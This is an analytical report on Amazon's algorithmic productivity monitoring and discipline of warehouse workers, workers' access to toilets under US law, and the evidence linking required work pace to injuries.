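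According to a 2020 document, the system identified workers for possible discipline only if they were in the slowest 5% and also worked at half the expected rate or less. The second condition was an important safeguard, because without it some workers would always be listed, however fast everyone worked. The committee could not establish whether this condition still applies, so it is unclear how severe the present system is.

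Managers may speak to slow workers well before any formal discipline. At several facilities, junior managers have to "audit" the slowest people on every shift, using software that lists the checks due that day. Under one checklist, the manager must ask for the worker's rate and takt time from the last shift, and under another, the manager must check whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. A junior manager told the committee that she was uncomfortable having to make people work harder, and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?"

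### The 2018 letter and the word "quota"

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote about its disciplinary system to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that hears complaints of unfair treatment by employers. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the letter described a system that generated warnings and terminations over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of its workforce, had lost their jobs for inefficiency in about a year. NZ Herald quotes the dismissal rule, under which the system automatically produced a termination notice for a worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within 12 months.

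When the letter became public in 2019, Amazon told CBS News that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees, and said managers could intervene. The radio station KUOW reports that managers checked workers' reasons for absences every day and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. The two accounts are compatible if the software issued each notice by default and a manager could cancel it.

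Amazon also had reason to stress different parts of the process each time. The letter answered a former employee who said the company had dismissed them for legally protected activity, and an automatic process would have left no room for a supervisor's grudge. In 2019 Amazon was accused of letting machines fire people, so stressing the managers' role was the better defence. Neither statement includes the most useful figure, which is how often managers cancelled a warning.

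Managers may not always be lenient. Their own superiors judge them by the facility's output, and they have to explain missed goals to site and regional leaders. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused discipline for speed and quality. An internal team found that managers then wrote up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety.

Amazon has also repeatedly denied having quotas. In 2022 it called the idea "a misconception", and in June 2024 it said it had no "fixed quotas". In a January 2020 letter to members of Congress, it referred instead to "target performance expectations". The committee calls this a word game. Amazon's denial has some merit if a quota means a fixed number, since the committee itself acknowledges that expected speeds vary between sites and even within one job at one site.

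But if a quota is any speed target that a worker can be disciplined for missing, Amazon has used quotas. Reuters found that the company had faulted a New Jersey worker for reaching 94% of the productivity goal, though the worker had exceeded it in previous weeks. The weekly ranking is also a quota by this definition, and in one respect it is harsher than a fixed number. Workers can check their progress against a fixed number during a shift, but they can't know the speed needed to stay out of the slowest 5% until the week is over. The definition matters because several US states now regulate warehouse quotas.

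### Monitoring and strain

*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), from the University of Illinois Chicago, reports the largest independent survey of Amazon's US warehouse workers. It analyses answers from 1,484 current front-line workers at 451 facilities in 42 states. Gutelius and Pinto recruited respondents between April and August 2023, mostly through Facebook advertisements, and offered a chance to win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. To catch fraud, they included a fake warehouse code in the question about where people worked and discarded any response that used it.

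The researchers weighted the answers to match the gender, race and ethnicity of Amazon's warehouse workforce. Black workers, for example, were about 17% of the sample but nearly a third of the workforce, so their answers counted almost double. This weighting cannot correct for the possibility that people with a grievance were more likely to click on the advertisement. The Ford Foundation helped fund the work, as did the National Employment Law Project and Oxfam America, which both campaign on workers' rights.

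Of the workers surveyed, 45% found it hard to keep up with the pace and 44% could not take breaks when they needed them. For 23%, the expected rate made it hard to find time for the toilet always or most of the time. The survey also included questions from a representative survey of American warehouse workers in general:

| Always or most of the time, the company's technology: | Amazon | All warehouses |
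|---|---|---|
| can tell when the worker is not actively working | 77% | 47% |
| measures the worker's speed in detail | 72% | 58% |
| ranks the worker's pace against co-workers' | 58% | 46% |

About 41% of the workers had been injured on the job at Amazon, and 52% felt burned out. Among those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% had been injured and 78% felt burned out, compared with 26% and 15% of those who never felt it. Gutelius and Pinto conclude that pace and monitoring contribute to injuries. The pattern fits that conclusion, but they surveyed people only once, and an injured worker may feel more pressure because the same target has become harder to reach. The injury and burnout figures also cover only current workers, so they may understate the harm. Of 307 workers who had quit and answered a shorter set of questions, 12% gave injury or ill health from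 the job as their main reason for leaving, and another 18% gave the workload or pace.

However, 61% of respondents said they could meet their target without risking their safety or health, and 64% said safety was a high priority at the company. A sample made up mainly of aggrieved workers would be unlikely to produce those figures. They also give some support to Amazon's claim that most people can meet its expectations, although a large minority did not say they could do so safely.

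European data cover far more kinds of work. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by the EU agency Eurofound, uses a 2024 survey of working conditions across the EU, in which 19% of employees reported that a computer program monitored their performance. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more job strain, which Eurofound defines as job demands that exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as autonomy and support. Performance monitoring was more consistently linked to poorer health and well-being than the other two functions examined, task allocation and scheduling.

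Among people in already strained jobs, those under such monitoring also reported more exhaustion and work-family conflict than the strain alone would predict. Eurofound describes this extra effect as small. These are all associations, and employers may choose to monitor the jobs that were most demanding to begin with.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), researchers for the European Commission, found that physical monitoring, such as tracking people's movements, was consistently associated with worse working conditions, while monitoring digital activity had modest negative associations or none. A warehouse scanner does both, since it logs each task and where the worker did it. Results from office software are therefore a poor guide to the scanner's effects.

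### How workers game the measures

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon workers respond to these measures. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers over two years and interviewed 16 members from 16 facilities. The interviewees were mostly in their twenties and none was a manager, so the study is better evidence of what workers do than of how many do it. Most of its evidence dates from the period of the five-minute rule.

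The interviewees called their methods "tricks". One stower with ten copies of the same book scanned a copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten books away at once, which sharply reduced his takt time. A picker printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them in one place to avoid walking to each shelf. Others logged out when the software gave them a route with widely spaced items, waited five minutes for it to assign the route to somebody else, and logged back in for a better one.

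These tricks make the data less reliable as a measure of effort. They may also make work harder for others, because a target based on the group's recent rates will include the inflated rates of those who used the tricks. The worker left with the route where stops are far apart will also look slower through no fault of their own.

Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where machine operators competed to beat their piece-rate quotas. The game relieved their boredom and gave them some sense of control, but also led them to produce more for the company. Amazon's workers likewise put much of their ingenuity into reaching the rate, and the researchers found little collective resistance to it.

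One worker said that the 15-minute paid break counted as working time when the rate was calculated, so people had to make up the time later in the shift. Some workers stretched the break by leaving an item one scan short of completion and scanning it when they returned. Because the system timed breaks from scan to scan, they did not lose part of the break to handling the next item.

Workers used some of the tricks just to go to the toilet. A stower who needed a few minutes away would ask a friend at the next station to stow one item for him, which restarted the clock before the gap grew long enough to count. Pickers opened a menu on their screens before they left, because time with the menu open did not count towards the time since their last scan.

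## Access to a toilet

Amazon's warehouses have toilets, but the stower who asks a friend to restart the clock before going to one lacks usable access. Access is usable when a toilet exists, it is near enough to reach in time, and the worker can use it when the need arises without a penalty. Penalties include not only formal warnings but also a lower rate, a lost bonus or a supervisor's mockery, all of which can deter people from going. An inspector can count toilets and measure the walk in a single visit, but most disputes are about whether people feel free to go, which takes longer to find out.

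### The right to use a toilet in US law

The sanitation standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to provide toilets based on the number of employees of each sex. UCB Journal reproduces the table, which requires one toilet for up to 15 people, five for 81 to 110, and one more for every 40 people above 150. The standard does not expressly require employers to let workers use the toilets. The law professor Marc Linder and the urogynaecologist Ingrid Nygaard, both of the University of Iowa, criticised this gap in *Void where prohibited* (1998). They also raised it with OSHA, according to Newswise's *OSHA Agrees with UI Professors*, and the agency responded in April 1998 with a memorandum to its regional offices.

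In *Interpretation of 29 CFR 1910.141(c)(1)(i)*, Miles (1998), then OSHA's director of compliance programs, argued that the rule requiring employers to provide toilets already implied a right to use them. To "provide" something ordinarily means to make it available, and a toilet that workers may not use for long periods is not available to them. The required number of toilets rises with the workforce so that nobody has to wait in a long line. The rule exempts mobile crews only if they have transport immediately available to a nearby toilet, which Miles took as a sign that people at fixed workplaces should have equally prompt access. Any restriction therefore has to be reasonable and must not cause extended delays.

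Miles did not say how many minutes make a delay "extended", so inspectors have to judge each complaint separately. They consider how long people wait, how often supervisors refuse, the employer's reasons, whether the policy allows for medical needs and whether anyone has fallen ill. Linder later asked whether a fixed interval between visits would have been simpler. OSHA (2003) replied that it would not, because the need varies with pregnancy, prostate health, medication, stress, temperature and what a person has drunk, and because some jobs need constant cover. These are good reasons not to fix how often people may go, but weaker reasons not to set a maximum wait after a request, which would work whether somebody goes twice a shift or eight times.

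The few numbers in OSHA's guidance concern distance. Farmworkers must have a toilet within a quarter of a mile, and according to OSHA's *Restrooms and Sanitation Requirements*, mobile workers should be able to reach one in less than ten minutes. OSHA sets no distance inside buildings, but J. J. Keller's *How close must restrooms be located to employees* (2025) quotes a 1983 letter in which the agency considered it unreasonable for the toilets on one floor to serve 20 floors. OSHA (2006) told one worker that an employer may lock the toilets and make workers sign out a key, provided that the rule is reasonable and doesn't make anyone wait too long.

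By the end of 2002, OSHA had issued only about twelve citations under this interpretation for denying access. It told Linder that its offices first encourage employers and workers to agree on a procedure, so the number of citations understates what it did. But it had not asked those offices to count complaints and could not say whether the memorandum had led to more complaints.

State law can add to the federal rule. Minnesota employers must allow workers adequate time in every four hours of work to use the nearest convenient toilet. The law firm Felhaber describes a Minnesota case in which a judge let a worker's claim proceed. The judge reasoned, as Miles did, that a toilet she was not allowed to use had not been "provided".

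### Asking permission on a production line

On a production line, a worker usually cannot leave until somebody takes over, so access depends on staffing. Miles accepted this arrangement as long as there were enough relief workers. The number needed can partly be calculated. Suppose 40 people each leave the line twice in an eight-hour shift, for ten minutes each time. They need 800 minutes of cover, and two relief workers have 960 minutes between them. But requests come at irregular times, and if they are random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about ten minutes. A third relief worker cuts this to about one minute. Each of the three would then have nothing to cover for 44% of the shift on average, which a manager who counts only output would see as waste.

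Supervisors refused workers permission to use the toilet long before they had software to help them. In *Lavatory and Liberty* (2012), the political theorist Corey Robin retells a case from Linder and Nygaard's book. Women at a Nabisco food plant in Oxnard, California, complained in a 1995 lawsuit that supervisors had told them to urinate in their clothes or face three days' suspension for going to the toilet without permission. They wore adult diapers, or cheaper sanitary pads and toilet paper, and several developed bladder and urinary tract infections.

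Oxfam America's 2016 campaign report *No Relief* describes similar conditions in poultry plants. Workers at several companies reported waits that could reach an hour or more, and some wore diapers or urinated where they stood. At a Tyson plant in Texas, workers had to sign a sheet when they left and return within ten minutes or risk a disciplinary point. A woman at a Perdue plant also had ten minutes. She spent two minutes walking each way, two removing and replacing protective clothing, and two disinfecting, which left at most two minutes to use the toilet.

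The charity and its partners interviewed workers largely through labour organisations, and most of those quoted used false names for fear of retaliation. It also cites two surveys by campaigning groups. Of 266 poultry workers in Alabama, nearly 80% said they could not take toilet breaks when needed. In Minnesota, 86% said they got fewer than two toilet breaks a week, presumably not counting visits at lunchtime. These samples may well overrepresent people with complaints. In hundreds of interviews, only a handful of workers said their employer respected their need to use the toilet. Most of them worked in unionised plants, where people felt able to leave the line if the wait became too long.

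Tyson replied that workers could leave the line at any time, that it did not tolerate supervisors who refused to let them, and that it could not check claims without names and places. Perdue called the accounts inconsistent with its policies and practices. *U.S. Poultry Workers Denied Bathroom Breaks, Wear Diapers To Work* (2016) quotes a statement from the industry's trade groups describing such cases as "extremely rare".

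The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, provided a better check. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2017), it interviewed meat and poultry workers away from the plants in five states, and workers in all five states described toilet access as a problem. GAO acknowledges that the interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they do suggest how the companies and the workers could both be telling the truth. One industry representative told GAO that some supervisors probably deny access to maximise output. A head office can sincerely permit toilet breaks while judging supervisors by how many birds they process.

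OSHA officials told GAO that they did not think the problem was widespread, and pointed to the small number of citations. OSHA had issued four to meat and poultry plants between 2005 and 2016. It withdrew three after settlements, and the employer was contesting the fourth. But inspectors did not always ask about toilets unless somebody had complained or a special programme required it, and many workers were afraid to speak up inside the plant. Under those conditions, one would expect few citations even if the problem were common. GAO recommended that OSHA gather more information. According to the Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats, four members of Congress later wrote to the Labor Secretary to question OSHA's rejection of GAO's advice.

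### Long walks, timers and break codes

A warehouse picker can often go to the toilet without asking anyone, but the time is recorded and later counts against them. If the toilet is four minutes' walk away and the picker spends three minutes there, the trip takes 11 minutes. Three trips in a shift take 33 minutes, 24 of them spent walking. The Markup's *Fighting for the Right to Pee* (2021) reports that Yesenia Barrera said Amazon dismissed her after about 60 minutes of time off task, partly because of three toilet breaks in a ten-hour shift. Amazon had recently settled a class action in California by 27 warehouse workers who complained of inadequate toilet and rest breaks. A company representative later told Fanger (*Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down*, 2024) that Amazon had no "function known as Time Off Task" and referred instead to a policy called "Time Logged In".

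In many call centres, the software records why agents pause, because they choose a code for lunch, training or the toilet when they stop taking calls. An employer could use the code to leave toilet time out of an agent's targets, but could just as easily use it to enforce a limit, which denies usable access to anyone who needs more time. TMCnet, a trade publication, reports that a Scottish call centre asked staff to sign a contract limiting toilet breaks to 1% of the shift, or less than five minutes in eight hours. *Bathroom Breaks* (Janisch, 2020) describes a 2014 Chicago case in which a union complained that a company tracked toilet visits with swipe cards and allowed 30 minutes a week. The union said that managers had disciplined 19 workers and offered rewards to people who did not use the toilet.

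### Drivers

Delivery drivers don't hold up a production line when they stop, and often have no supervisor nearby, but they may have no toilet to use. In early 2021, US congressman Mark Pocan referred on Twitter to Amazon workers urinating in bottles. Amazon replied from its account, "If that were true, nobody would work for us." According to Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety that gathers union and press reports, The Intercept then published an Amazon email from May 2020 reprimanding workers for urinating in bottles and defecating in bags. Amazon apologised to Pocan. Its managers had therefore known of the practice for months when the company denied it, and had treated it as misconduct.

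A set route can leave no time for a toilet stop even when no rule forbids one. Suppose the nearest toilet is nine minutes' drive away, just within OSHA's guidance for mobile workers. The detour takes about 20 minutes, and at two and a half minutes per delivery the driver falls eight deliveries behind. If the routing software allows no time for this, the driver has to catch up or finish late. OSHA's rules protect employees, but many couriers are independent contractors.

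Workers at firms other than Amazon also lack access to toilets. In a 2020 survey by the British union Unite, 70% of more than 6,000 drivers said they lacked adequate access to toilets and washing facilities during a normal day. In 2025, according to Unite, the bus company Stagecoach told its Manchester drivers to urinate in bottles if they had to. In 2022 a train hit and killed a British train driver who may have left his cab to urinate. His union had already complained that this type of train had no toilet and that the timetable left no time to use one between services.

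Some remedies give workers access to more toilets. A New York City law, in force since January 2022, requires restaurants to let app couriers use the toilet when they collect an order. This helps couriers who collect from restaurants, but not those who deliver parcels to houses. Amazon's Indian business announced rest points with toilets in 2024, starting with five sites and allowing visits of up to 30 minutes. Britain's rail regulator instead addressed scheduling, telling operators in 2025 that staff must not go more than four hours without access to a toilet. That is too long for many people, but schedulers can at least check timetables against the limit.

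### Holding on and drinking less

The medical studies that Miles cites link infrequent urination to urinary tract infections, which can worsen and, in rare cases, damage the kidneys. Researchers have also associated these infections during pregnancy with low birthweight. People who delay defecation can develop constipation, abdominal pain and haemorrhoids.

*Bathroom Breaks* (Johnson, Chaumont Menendez and Trout, 2019), written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, summarises later research and adds incontinence to the possible harms. Its sources include a meta-analysis of women's occupations and urinary symptoms, a survey of Iowa teachers, a review of illness among taxi drivers, and interviews with nurses and midwives. Randomly assigning workers to years without proper toilet access would be unethical, so the long-term evidence compares people whose jobs also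 differ in other ways. This evidence makes harm plausible but does not show how much risk an extra hour's wait adds.

Short-term effects are easier to test. Johnson and colleagues cite two studies of attention and the urge to urinate, one of them in healthy adults, and conclude that people with a full bladder concentrate less and hurry. They infer that workers in this state may be more likely to hurt themselves or others. This is a reasonable concern for somebody driving a bus or using a knife, but accident records would be stronger evidence than tests of attention.

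Many workers drink less so that they won't need the toilet. Half of the teachers in the Iowa survey did so, as did 68% of Connecticut bus drivers in a union survey, some of whom also ate less. One poultry worker told Oxfam America that he had stopped drinking much water because he went four to six hours without a break, and that he suffered severe leg cramps. Drinking less is particularly bad for people who work in heat, who may need to drink a lot. It also misleads the employer, since a dehydrated worker makes fewer trips to the toilet and has a better record.

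Poor toilet access affects some workers more than others. Women generally need to urinate more often than men and get far more urinary infections, and menstruation adds visits that take longer. In pregnancy, the kidneys produce more urine and the growing uterus presses on the bladder. A woman eight months pregnant at a Case Farms poultry plant told Oxfam America that she still waited 15 to 30 minutes or longer to use the toilet, drank little and had already had an infection. Older workers, men with enlarged prostates and people with bowel or bladder conditions also need more visits. Some medicines increase the need to urinate, so poor access can make them hard to take. Cold air increases it too, and poultry plants are kept at around 40°F (4°C).

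US disability law gives some workers a stronger claim to toilet breaks. Scherer explains in *Warning*, a 2021 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that employers must accommodate disabled workers who need extra toilet breaks unless this causes undue hardship. However, a worker normally has to disclose the condition to use that right.

### The worry about open-ended breaks

Employers fear that a worker could avoid any target by claiming to need the toilet. When California was considering a law on warehouse quotas in 2021, the state's retailers' association objected to "potentially open-ended employee access to bathroom facilities" because it would make production standards harder to enforce. In a comment on Robin's essay, Jessica Flanigan, who had worked in food service, argues that people who waste working time leave more work for their colleagues.

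OSHA replied to Linder that employers may still discipline people who break legitimate work rules. This is of limited help because a supervisor can rarely tell a real need from a false one, and trying to do so can be degrading. Robin cites a union leader who said that managers at a Jim Beam distillery in Kentucky told women to report the start of their periods to the personnel department.

An employer may be able to tolerate some abuse of toilet breaks. If five of 100 pickers each waste 20 minutes a day on invented toilet trips, the firm loses 100 of 48,000 working minutes, or about 0.2%. A limit of six minutes a day, as in the Chicago case, might recover most of that time, but it would also apply to the other 95 pickers, including anyone who is pregnant or ill. The loss is greater on a production line, where one absence can stop everybody, and there the employer has a real need for notice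 and relief workers. In either workplace, a manager can talk privately to anyone whose absences are unusually long instead of setting a limit for everyone.

### How much software adds

At Nabisco, supervisors could keep workers from the toilet simply by refusing permission. The Texas poultry plant used a sign-out sheet. Jim Beam's managers tracked toilet visits in spreadsheets and disciplined 45 employees before bad publicity forced the company to drop the policy in 2002. Thin staffing and pressure for output caused these restrictions, and both can exist without an algorithm. The surveys also do not suggest that the most automated workplaces are the worst. Among surveyed Amazon workers, 23% usually struggled to find time for the toilet, while nearly 80% of those surveyed in Alabama could not go when they needed to. The questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but the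 gap does not support the idea that software created the problem.

Software makes it much easier to penalise absences. A supervisor fails to notice some and ignores others, while a scanner log records every gap for every worker. Software also changes how employers restrict toilet use, which matters under OSHA's test. Miles told inspectors to look at refusals and waiting times, and a warehouse where workers can go freely but receive a warning later may have neither. Scherer argues that OSHA's interpretation also forbids policies that effectively penalise toilet use. This seems right, since a worker who expects a warning for going is hardly free to go "when they need to". But an inspector would have to examine the disciplinary records to discover the penalty.

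The same technology could help enforce the rule on a production line. If workers pressed a button to request relief, the system could log the time of each request and the time cover arrived. An inspector could then get waiting times from the log, whereas GAO and Oxfam America had to reconstruct them from the memories of frightened workers.

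## Pace and injury

A log of requests for toilet relief would be new, but US employers already have to log injuries. They must record any work-related injury or illness that causes death, loss of consciousness, time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer, or that needs more than first aid. The recordable injury rate is the number of these cases per 100 full-time workers a year:

recordable injury rate = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

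The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. OSHA publishes the figures for each warehouse, so anyone can compare companies. But the logs do not include how fast people worked or were required to work, so they cannot show by themselves whether a faster required pace causes more injuries.

A faster pace could injure people in two main ways. Picking more items an hour means more bending and reaching, with less time for the same muscles to recover, which can lead to a musculoskeletal disorder (MSD), or damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints. People in a hurry may also skip precautions, such as fetching a ladder or waiting for help with a heavy box. Amazon accepts at least the first point. According to the Senate HELP Committee, its ergonomics policy includes a chart that rates MSDs as "very likely" when somebody repeats a movement often and for much of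 a shift. The dispute is over whether the speeds Amazon requires are high enough to injure people, and how many injuries a slower pace would prevent.

### Amazon's rate and everyone else's

In 2023, Amazon's US warehouses recorded 6.5 injuries per 100 workers, compared with an average of 4.8 for all US warehouses. Amazon raises that average itself because it employs more than a third of the country's warehouse workers, so the Senate staff also compared it with all other warehouses combined. They found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of the others in every year from 2017 to 2023. "Nearly double" slightly overstates the gap in the later years. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, gives a rate of 3.7 for the other warehouses in both 2023 and 2024. Amazon's rate was 76% higher in 2023 and 66% higher in 2024, when it fell to 6.2.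 The gap is wider for injuries that led to time off or lighter duties, with rates of 5.9 at Amazon and 3.0 at other warehouses in 2024.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, for which the official average was 5.4 in 2023. Amazon argues that this is the right group because the buildings it includes in the comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But only 168 of its 419 warehouses had more than 1,000 employees, and those 168 accounted for 79% of all employment in the group. Amazon was therefore comparing itself largely with itself. NELP's *The Injury Crisis in U.S. Warehouses* (2024), from the campaigning National Employment Law Project, made the comparison by size with Amazon taken out:

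| Recordable injuries per 100 workers, 2023 | Warehouses of all sizes | Warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| All companies except Amazon | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| TJX (owner of TJ Maxx) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Walmart | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Size explains almost none of the gap. Amazon also objects that competitors file their injuries under different industry codes (The Nation, 2024). The average for "warehouses" may therefore cover different kinds of work, which could affect the size of the gap. Amazon points out that its courier and delivery sites recorded 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, below that industry's average of 9.7. But independent companies employ most of the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels, while the industry average presumably includes many firms' own drivers.

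Amazon's injury rate has fallen considerably. The company reports that the US rate for all its operations dropped by 28% between 2019 and 2023. Starting from 2019 makes the improvement look larger, because the warehouse rate that year was 9.0, 24% higher than in 2017. Between 2017 and 2023, the warehouse rate fell by only about 10%. In its report on 2025, Amazon says that the warehouse rate fell by 16% in a year and by 39% over six years, which implies a rate of between 5.2 and 5.5. That is about a quarter below the 2017 rate, but still well above the 3.7 that other warehouses recorded in 2024. Some of the latest fall may reflect a wider trend, since injuries and illnesses fell across American private industry in 2025 for the third year running, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*.

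The Strategic Organizing Center's data for all Amazon's US operations show that the combined rate of injuries leading to time off or lighter duties barely changed between 2020 and 2024. Cases causing time off fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, but cases leading to lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Amazon stresses that injuries causing time off fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023. Lighter duties may suit an injured worker better than staying at home, but moving cases from one category to the other does not prevent injuries.

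The Senate staff suggest that Amazon's MSD problem is getting worse, noting that MSDs grew from 45% of its recordable injuries in 2021 to 57% in 2023. But the overall injury rate fell over the same period. Multiplying the shares by the rates gives about 3.6 MSDs per 100 workers in 2021 and 3.7 in 2023, so the MSD rate stayed roughly constant while other injuries became rarer. Amazon reports that its MSD rate fell 32% in the five years to 2024.

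Amazon's main argument from these trends is that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have declined, which would be odd if speed caused injuries. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting steps between supplier and buyer. If that is right, delivery times are weak evidence of how fast a picker has to work.

Injuries during busy weeks provide some evidence about the effect of pace. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, 35% more than the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. More people work longer hours in those weeks, which could raise the number of injuries even if the rate stayed the same. However, internal Amazon reports reviewed by Senate staff show that injury rates also peak during the big sales. Overtime, new recruits and understaffing could all contribute.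 In the 2021 Prime Day season, for example, Amazon filled only 71% of the jobs it needed to.

### Robots that bring the shelves

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day to move goods. In a robotic one, wheeled robots carry racks of goods to workers who stand at fixed stations. Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student who reviewed press and union investigations, relays an estimate that this raised the average worker's target from about 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400. Taylor's pig-iron labourers got most of the rest for their arms while walking back empty-handed. A picker at a robotic station has no such walk and repeats the same few movements three or four times as often.

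In 2019, Amazon's robotic warehouses recorded 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% more than its other sites. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Candace Dixon, who filled racks at one of Amazon's robotic warehouses, had to scan an item every 11 seconds. In two months she lifted nearly 100,000 items and was left with bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

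The higher rate could have other causes, because robotic and traditional sites may differ in size, goods and staff turnover. Tracy is a single warehouse, and injuries were rising across Amazon's warehouses in the late 2010s. Robots also differ in their effects. Amazon has since introduced machines that lift and sort packages or push heavy carts, which should reduce the strain on workers. The robots that carry racks also save workers effort, but Amazon offset much of this by raising targets.

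In 2022, an Amazon data team looked for the same pattern in figures from January 2017 to April 2022. It found "a strong correlation between injury and productivity metrics" at robotic warehouses that handle smaller goods, but weak or no correlation in several other parts of the business, which it could not explain. An Amazon witness later testified that the analysis was unreliable because it ignored other influences on injuries, such as how long workers had been in the job. This gap is serious because a busy warehouse that hires many newcomers could have high output and many injuries even if its pace harmed nobody.

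### Project Soteria

In the spring of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, injuries in Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell to 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 workers and tested 42 variables, including staffing, the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled, customer demand, warnings and earlier injuries.

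Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March and paused speed-related discipline about two weeks later. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the beginning of May. Idle time rose, and the team suggested that workers were breaking up long stretches of fast work.

Of the variables they tested, the researchers found the strongest links between injuries and customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour, and the total weight lifted. They also found that, at some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for speed and more than doubled after a second or final one. They reported that every 15 additional hours of flexible time (leave a worker could take without risking the job) reduced an average full-time worker's likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

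The team attributed the first result to stress and the fear of dismissal, but it could also arise because injuries lead to warnings. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, receive a warning for it, and report the injury a week later when the pain gets worse.

A similar problem affects the result for flexible time. Workers who are already in pain use up their leave, so those with none left are more likely to report an injury. An Amazon document raises the related objection that some types of worker may have both low leave balances and a high risk of injury in any job. The team's figures are also inconsistent. The team predicted that cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25%, but its figure of 15% per 15 hours implies a rise of about 16%.

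The pause in discipline is better evidence because it applied to everyone, whether or not they were already hurt. The team concluded that the pause had helped to lower the injury rate. But it coincided with the end of rate monitoring, the extra leave and the other upheavals of the pandemic. A statistical model can separate the effects of these changes only to the extent that they varied independently between sites or weeks. Injury reporting may also have changed, because workers who feared infection or had unlimited leave could stay at home with a sore back instead of reporting it.

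Soteria's researchers recommended keeping the pause while they studied it further, and apparently proposed testing more flexible time at a limited number of sites. Senior leaders turned down both ideas. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or increasing late deliveries. The team then suggested limiting automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon did this when it resumed discipline in October 2020, but later went back to 5%.

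When Amazon's leaders refused the changes in 2020, they objected to the cost, and the documents from that time contain no sign that they doubted the findings. Amazon now says that the study was unsound, and it may have been. But the leaders could have tested cheaply whether the 15% was real by trying flexible time at a few sites.

### Moving pickers to other jobs

Between April and June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State tested one of Soteria's ideas by moving pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Average speed dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

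This result is encouraging for employers as well as workers, because the loss of output seems to have been temporary. But the evidence is weak, since the Senate staff's account gives neither the number of injuries nor a comparison group. At a single warehouse, a 50% fall over three months could mean four injuries instead of eight. Injuries there might have been unusually high that spring, or they might also have fallen at similar sites that did not rotate workers.

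If the result holds up, it is better evidence about repetition than about speed. A picker who makes 300 picks an hour makes 2,700 in a shift with nine working hours. If the picker spends a quarter of the shift on another job, the total falls to 2,025 at the same speed, or 1,755 at 260 an hour. The muscles used for picking do up to about a third less work, even though the picker never has to move slowly. The benefit depends on which job the picker does for the rest of the shift. Amazon has since introduced rotation at some sites, but some workers told the Senate staff that their managers applied it inconsistently or moved them only between the jobs with the most musculoskeletal disorders.

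The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon had made the Washington scheme permanent. In the document describing the pilot, Amazon notes that earlier research had suggested a limit of 1,900 picks a shift. The company had chosen instead to limit the time people spent picking.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

Another Amazon project, Elderwand, arrived at nearly the same limit in about 2021. It estimated how much compression the lower backs of pickers in robotic warehouses accumulated over a ten-hour shift. The total passed the recommended level at between 1,690 and 1,940 picks, depending on the assumptions. Elderwand proposed the upper figure as the maximum, which is about 216 picks an hour over nine working hours. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks a shift, or 266 an hour, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000 a shift.

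The project promised that a limit of 1,940 would reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1%. This is exactly the percentage by which picks would fall:

(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

The promised 19% reduction in injuries therefore seems to depend on risk being proportional to the number of picks. But by the same document's estimate, each additional 100 picks raises the risk of injury by only 0.7% to 0.9%, so the proposed cut of 458 picks would lower it by 3.2% to 4.1%. A 19% reduction would require each 100 picks to add more than 4%. If 100 pickers a year developed an MSD at the current pace, the limit would spare 19 of them under the promised reduction, but three or four under the lower estimate.

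The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to adopt the limit. To handle the same number of goods at 1,940 picks a shift, Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts. If each picker's risk fell by 19.1%, total injuries would stay the same but be spread over more people. If it fell by only 4%, total injuries would rise by nearly a fifth. The limit would reduce total injuries only if risk rose faster than the number of picks, for example if back injuries were rare up to a certain load and common above it. Elderwand's limit relies on a threshold of this kind, but neither of its risk estimates includes one.

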